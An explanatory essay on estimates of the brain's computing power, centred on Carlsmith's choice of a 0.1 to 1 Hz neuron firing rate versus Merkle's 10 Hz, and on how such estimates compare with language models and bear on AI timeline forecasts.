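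### How Carlsmith chose 0.1 to 1 Hz

Carlsmith began with recordings from living animals and found that neurons usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times per second (Hz). A review by Barth and Poulet lists many recordings from rats, with almost no rates above 10 Hz. The experts Carlsmith spoke to mostly used averages between 1 and 10 Hz. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used 1 Hz, and another neuroscientist, Konrad Kording, suggested roughly 10 Hz.

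He then moved towards the low end because of Lennie's energy budget and the bias of electrodes towards active cells. He thought AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2 Hz sounded reasonable and gave the most weight to the energy evidence. He lowered the top of the range from 2 to 1 Hz, partly because he was working to the nearest power of ten and partly because Lennie regarded even 0.94 Hz, the result of Lennie's most favourable assumptions, as an overestimate.

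The rest is multiplication:

> 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 Hz = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second
>
> 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals × 1 to 100 FLOPs = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

He considers it plausible that this range covers learning as well as ordinary signalling between neurons, and that everything else the brain does would add little. Drawing on other methods as well, he judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He warns that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

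Carlsmith rejects a firing rate of 100 Hz but calls 10 Hz "more possible", though his best guess is lower. For 10 Hz to be right, Lennie's estimate would have to be wrong by one to two orders of magnitude. Carlsmith says a rate of 10 Hz would raise the high end of his own estimates from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Fixing the firing rate at 10 Hz, rather than extending it upwards, would raise the bottom of the range more than the top. The range would become 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale would rise about thirtyfold, from 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶. The energy problem with the top of the range would also become ten times worse.

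Carlsmith's range is wide partly because he multiplies all the low values together and then all the high ones. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the three errors are independent, the combined width on a logarithmic scale is the square root of the sum of the squared widths. Widths of 1, 1 and 2 orders of magnitude then combine to √6, or about 2.4, instead of 4, which gives a range of roughly 6 × 10¹³ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A generous allowance for rates up to 10 Hz changes this to 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷, raising the top about sixfold. These are not Carlsmith's figures, because he doesn't claim that his ranges have this meaning.

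### The case for keeping 10 Hz

The best defence of 10 Hz is that Merkle was estimating only to the nearest power of ten. On a logarithmic scale, any rate between about 3.2 and 32 Hz rounds to 10, so his figure would still be correct to that precision if the true average were 4 or 5 Hz.

Firing rates near 10 Hz have some support. Kording uses about 10 Hz, and Sarpeshkar, who designs circuits modelled on the brain, put the cortex at 5 to 10 Hz. Some areas of rodent cortex also average 5 to 10 Hz, and the highest of the recent human recordings implied about 5 Hz.

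Weighting by synapses could raise the average further. With the correlation of 0.3 used in the earlier example, the high estimate for the human neocortex would rise from 4 Hz to 5.7 Hz.

The 2012 estimate by Martins and colleagues is the most detailed in the table, because it treats different types of neuron in different regions separately. It gives 4.3 × 10¹⁵ spike arrivals per second. Spread over 2 to 4 × 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 11 to 22 arrivals per synapse per second. This would be even stronger support for 10 impulses per second, but by Lennie's figures so many arrivals would take more than twice the energy the entire brain uses. Each arrival may take less energy in the cerebellum than those figures imply, but most synapses are in the cortex.

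The lower figure of 5.7 Hz has the same problem. Even with the 2020 paper's very low energy per spike, the human cortex could sustain only about 3 Hz after a fairly small allowance for resting voltages and upkeep. That is just below the 3.2 Hz needed to round up to Merkle's 10 when rounding to the nearest power of ten.

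## What "brain-equivalent" means and what it tells a forecaster

People call a computer "brain-equivalent" in at least three senses. It may have enough computing power to do what a brain does by any method, to do it in roughly the way a brain does, or to run a system that people could find by training. Carlsmith separates these senses because each can lead to a different number of FLOP/s. He also considers looser analogies with computers, but thinks they either reduce to one of the first two senses or raise problems of their own.

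### Enough, brain-like or findable

If a program can use any method to match human performance, the relevant figure is the minimum computation the best possible program would need. Nobody knows that minimum, and it could be far below what the brain uses. A person who multiplies two 32-bit numbers in their head uses a great many spikes, while a computer uses one FLOP. But Paul Christiano expects that for at least some tasks the brain is close to maximally efficient and uses most of its resources. If he is right, the minimum for the full range of human tasks can't be very far below the brain's total.

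A count of spike arrivals is most relevant to the brain-like sense of "brain-equivalent", because it estimates the computing power needed to run a model with the brain's neurons, synapses and spikes. It is hard to decide how brain-like the model has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules. Merkle's formula uses one level of detail from that range, and Carlsmith found no principled way to show that any level is the right one.

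The findable sense of "brain-equivalent" depends on training methods, data and budgets. Carlsmith prefers a version that counts the FLOP/s the first human-built systems to do these tasks will use, since that number is the most relevant to a forecast. He thinks comparisons with existing AI systems are better evidence about it than synapse counts are.

A spike count can suggest how much computing power is enough, but not how much is needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge across a river that already has one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need only 10,000. Similarly, if a model that uses one FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse could do everything a brain does, 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would be enough for 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses at 1 Hz, but a more efficient program might use a thousandth of that. If the model leaves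 out something essential, the count doesn't show how much is enough either.

Counting a system's parts can greatly overestimate its computing power. The V100, an AI chip, has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times per second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick would give 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s the chip performs. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computing power in the same way. Wärnberg and Kumar, whom Carlsmith cites, suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. A program might be able to track those ten quantities without simulating the individual neurons.

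### Estimates that use no firing rate

Merkle made a second estimate from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

1. The retina's output cells, called ganglion cells, mostly compare the light at the centre of a small patch with the light around it. One comparison takes about 100 additions.
2. Each cell makes about 100 comparisons per second, or 10,000 additions.
3. The optic nerve has about a million axons, so the retina does 10¹⁰ additions per second.
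4. The retina has 10⁸ nerve cells and the brain has 10¹⁰ to 10¹², so the brain is 100 to 10,000 times larger.
5. The brain should therefore manage 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second.

Merkle notes that his estimate agrees well with Moravec's 10¹⁴, but this is partly luck, because two differences offset each other. Moravec allowed ten comparisons per second instead of 100, which makes his estimate for the retina ten times lower. He then scaled up by mass and volume by a factor of 100,000, ten times Merkle's largest factor. Combining Merkle's retina estimate with Moravec's scaling would give 10¹⁵, and combining Moravec's retina estimate with Merkle's smallest factor would give 10¹¹. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, Merkle's own method gives about 10¹³.

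The retina also does more than compare patches of light. It anticipates motion, adapts to brightness and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Two recent neural networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells would need roughly 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina. Scaling these figures up to the brain gives between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these totals little weight because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large. The rest of the brain may also differ from the retina in important ways, for instance by learning more.

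In 2019, Eric Drexler estimated the brain's computing power by dividing the FLOP/s that an AI system uses for a human task by the share of the brain that supposedly does the same task. If speech recognition takes at least 0.1% of the brain, a recogniser that used 10⁹ FLOP/s implies at most 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. If translation takes 1%, Google's system, which used 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second, implies 10¹³. Drexler concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably equal or exceed the brain's capacity.

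The shares are guesses, and it isn't clear that they mean anything. Carlsmith compares estimating them to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. His own estimate starts with an image classifier that uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten pictures per second. He supposes that it would need 10 to 1,000 times as much compute to match human vision at this task, and that the task takes between 0.003% and 1% of the brain's capacity. This gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

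A ceiling comes from physics. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. For a 20-watt brain at 310 kelvins,

> 20 ÷ (1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second

Sandberg got 1.6 × 10²² in 2016 from a lower figure for the energy per bit, so both results are around 10²². The argument is weak because Landauer's principle limits only erasures, and in theory a computer that keeps enough information to run every step backwards can compute without erasing anything. Several physicists and computer scientists told Carlsmith that the brain is very unlikely to work this way, since it is warm, noisy and wasteful. Their reasoning is plausible, but it depends on what brains are like and hardly at all on Landauer's principle.

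The table divides each total by 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, at one operation per arrival, to find the firing rate that would match it.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Matching rate (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle, retina | 10¹²–10¹⁴ | 0.003–0.3 |
| Moravec, retina | 10¹⁴ | 0.3 |
| Drexler, speech and translation | 10¹²–10¹³ | 0.003–0.03 |
| Carlsmith, image recognition | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.03–1,000 |
| Networks that predict retinal spikes | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ | 33–330,000 |
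| Landauer limit | 7 × 10²¹ | 23 million |

The older estimates fit firing rates well below 10 Hz, but this is poor evidence for a low rate, because the operations they count are not spike arrivals. Merkle made the same point when he called additions "intuitively more powerful" than synapse operations and so was unsurprised that the brain does fewer of them. If each arrival counted as 100 operations, every rate in the table would fall a hundredfold. The Landauer limit doesn't rule out any firing rate that neurons can reach, since the refractory period caps them at about 1,000 Hz.

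The brain is also far from that limit if an arrival counts as a single bit. By Lennie's figures, one arrival uses about 140,000 ATP molecules, each releasing about 25 kT, which comes to some five million times the minimum for erasing a bit. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* raised a similar objection to Cannell's claim that the brain is close to the practical limits of efficiency, noting that thousands of molecules and ions move for every spike and the cell has to pump them back. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and that doing this reliably takes many charged particles.

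The disagreement is partly about how much computation each arrival performs. For the brain to come within a factor of 1,000 of the limit, each arrival would have to do work that erases about 5,000 bits. An 8-bit multiplication on an efficient digital design erases 512 bits, so 5,000 bits corresponds to about ten multiplications. That is within Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOPs per arrival, although a brain that does the same work with fewer erasures would be further from the limit.

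### A language model's weights and a brain's synapses

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses every active weight about once, at the two FLOPs per connection that are usual in artificial networks. (The weights are "active" because some models use only part of their network for any one token.) A model with 10¹¹ active weights that writes 50 tokens per second therefore needs

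> 10¹¹ weights × 50 tokens per second × 2 FLOPs ≈ 10¹³ FLOP/s

This leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier text, which becomes substantial for long documents.

| | Connections | Uses of each per second | Total uses per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 10¹¹ | 50 | 5 × 10¹² |
| Brain at 0.1 Hz | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Brain at 1 Hz | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
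| Brain at 10 Hz | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

The brain has 3,000 times as many connections as the model but uses each one far less often. At one FLOP per impulse arriving at a connection, the brain's total is 3, 30 or 300 times the model's 10¹³ FLOP/s, depending on the firing rate. Merkle guessed that rate, and it determines whether the model looks nearly as powerful as a brain or hundreds of times weaker.

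The figure of 50 uses per second depends on how fast the operator runs the model. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) puts human conversation at about 200 words per minute and a word at about two tokens. At that speed, the model would use each weight about seven times per second and need only 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If the same machine wrote for 100 people at once at 50 tokens per second each, it would use each weight 5,000 times per second.

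A model that performed as many FLOP/s as the brain would not necessarily be as capable. If someone replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers, it would perform as many FLOP/s as before but write gibberish. The brain also processes sight and sound, controls movement and keeps the body alive while producing speech, whereas a language model uses all its computing to produce text and has trained on far more writing than anyone could read. A model with a thirtieth of the brain's total can therefore beat most people at some tasks and fail at others that a child finds easy.

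The firing rate also affects comparisons of energy efficiency between the brain and AI chips. Olin-Ammentorp assumes 0.7 Hz, 20 watts and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which gives the brain 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in his survey fall short of the lower figure, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it. At Merkle's 10 Hz, the brain's range would be 50 to 500 trillion, and the chips would appear about 14 times less efficient relative to the brain.

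His other comparison doesn't depend on the firing rate. At 20 watts and 200 words per minute, the brain uses 6 joules per spoken word, and the 12 language models he examined used less than that per word on current chips. This calculation assigns all of the brain's energy to speech, which he defends by arguing that the brain can't switch off its other work.

### Memory, data movement and training

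A computer can run short of resources other than FLOP/s, such as memory. Eugene Izhikevich once simulated a network on the scale of the human brain but could not store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so the program regenerated the network's anatomy at every time step.

The V100, for example, performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s but holds only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes and reads about 10¹² bytes per second from its memory. The table shows how many V100s each job would take, assuming one byte per weight or synapse, one FLOP per arrival and a single user for the language model.

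| Chips needed for | Language model, 50 tokens per second | Brain at 0.1 Hz | Brain at 1 Hz | Brain at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| Reading weights | 5 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Storing weights | 3.3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Memory determines how many chips are needed at every firing rate in the table. Storing all the synapses would take 10,000 chips whether neurons fired at 0.1 Hz or 10 Hz, and most of the arithmetic units would be idle. Newer chips have more memory, up to 288 gigabytes in Olin-Ammentorp's survey, which would reduce the number needed to about 1,000.

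His estimate of the brain's memory, 59 to 590 terabytes, uses Bartol and colleagues' 4.7 bits per synapse, but nobody knows how much of that variation in synapse size stores anything useful. If most of it is redundant, the memory requirement could shrink as much as the FLOP/s requirement.

Operators get around slow memory by batching users' requests, so the chip reads each weight once for the whole batch. This lowers the energy per token, though each user may wait longer. Olin-Ammentorp points out that language models' good energy figures depend on batching, while a brain serves one person and responds quickly without it.

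The computation needed to train a system has to be estimated separately from the computation needed to run it. ResNet-152, an image classifier that Carlsmith mentions, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify one picture, but its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. The nearest human equivalent of training is everything the brain computes while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at one FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse, the total is 3 × 10²² FLOPs for an average firing rate of 0.1 Hz, 3 × 10²³ for 1 Hz and 3 × 10²⁴ for 10 Hz. These totals leave out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth.

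Learning also takes the brain much less energy. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life use about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters, even if the whole body's 100 watts count towards learning. That is about 22 megawatt-hours.

### What a hundredfold error does to a date

Suppose a forecaster expects a certain kind of AI once computing power reaches the brain's level, and uses 10 Hz when the true rate is 0.1 Hz. The target is then 100 times too high and the date too late. If computing power grows by a factor g each year, the delay is

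> years = log(100) ÷ log(g)

How long that is depends on which trend the forecaster follows. The table assumes that hardware price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar buys, doubles every two years. *Our latest work* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the AI company Anthropic increases its spending on computing about fourfold a year and OpenAI about threefold. If training gets a constant share of that money, training compute grows by the increase in spending times the improvement in hardware. Epoch AI also estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

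| Trend | Growth per year | Delay from a tenfold error | Delay from a hundredfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.4 | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| Training compute, spending up threefold | 4.2 | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| Training compute, spending up fourfold | 5.7 | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Cost of a given AI result | 13 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

The last row is the least certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier finding that prices fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a finding that the cost of solving problems fell about 25-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3-fold on another. At these rates, a hundredfold error corresponds to between eight months and four years of falling prices.

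Falling costs also make the brain's total a less useful target. They come partly from better software, which reduces the FLOPs needed for the same result, while the number of spikes in a brain stays the same. As another sign of this, Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models on several tests.

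Fast growth in spending can't make up for large errors indefinitely. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Another hundredfold increase would take it to $4 trillion a year. If spending levelled off, further progress would depend on better hardware and software, and with hardware alone the delay would again be 13 years.

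An error in the firing rate can also become a larger error in a forecast. Training compute depends on the size of the model and how much data it trains on. If a forecaster uses the brain's FLOP/s to set the model's size and assumes that larger models need proportionally more data, a hundredfold error in the firing rate becomes a 10,000-fold error in training compute. Training compute would take about five years to grow that much at the fastest rate in the table, and 27 years through better hardware alone.

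### How forecasters have used the number

Moravec and Kurzweil plotted computer power as a rising line and the brain's power as a level one, and looked for the year in which the lines cross. Both knew that AI would need software as well as hardware. Moravec argued that computer power was the "pacing factor" for AI, so software would follow once researchers had the machines. Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to the software problem.

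A lower assumed firing rate lowers the level line, so hardware reaches it sooner. Bostrom's 1998 forecast used 100 Hz. With 1 Hz, its date for sufficient hardware would have been about 13 years earlier, assuming price-performance doubled every two years. By 2020 the lines had crossed for most estimates. At the V100's price, chips for Merkle's 10¹⁶ operations per second would have cost about $1 million, counting each operation as one FLOP, and chips for 10¹⁴ would have cost $10,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, exceeded the top of Carlsmith's range. No AI system of that year could do most of what people do, so enough computing power was clearly not sufficient to produce one.

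Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this in 2020 by forecasting the computing power needed for training. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the forecast's reference points, or "biological anchors", which include the brain's computing power, the computation in a human lifetime and the computation in all of natural selection. Cotra combined them with projections of how much computing power developers could afford. The brain estimate, which drew on Carlsmith's work, was one uncertain input among several, and according to the review, modest changes to the inputs can move the forecast by decades.

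Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander doubted that the anchors measure the right thing. The computation that a brain or evolution used may have little to do with what an AI needs, and a better algorithm could quickly make the estimate obsolete. Carlsmith accepts a version of this. A task can't be done with fewer FLOP/s than it requires, but having enough doesn't mean that people know how to write the program. Superintelligent aliens might know how, while people take decades to work it out.

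The best reply is that training turns computing power into software. A developer who can afford more computing power can train larger models on more data and try more ideas, so its supply affects when the software arrives. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress". This supports forecasts based on computing power, but such forecasts don't need a brain estimate. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", which Barnett and Besiroglu published in 2023, instead uses scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computing power used to train a network and how well the network predicts text. The approach makes its own assumptions and gives noticeably different dates from Cotra's, but neither depends on neurons' firing rates.

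As of late 2026, growth in training compute has been a better guide to AI progress than the date when available computing power reaches an estimate of the brain's. In 2020, Cotra's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was around 2050. Two years later she moved it to around 2040. AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work, so 2050 now looks late, and 2040 may be late as well. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, and Bostrom's for superhuman AI, the first third of the century, have not yet passed. Even if those dates prove right, that won't show that the firing rates Kurzweil and Bostrom used were correct.

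Forecasters can now also test AI systems directly. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a report on how well six models did its own staff's work. A result like that is more useful for predicting when AI will be able to do a particular job than a better estimate of neuron firing rates.

The brain's total computing rate still matters for estimating how many brain-equivalents a given supply of electricity could run. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, give or take a factor of ten, and calls this its most contested parameter. At its figure of 10¹² FLOPs per joule for current hardware, one brain-equivalent takes 10 kilowatts. If the brain instead has 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving one impulse per second, and each impulse counts as one FLOP, a brain-equivalent would take 300 watts, and the same supply could run 33 times as many.
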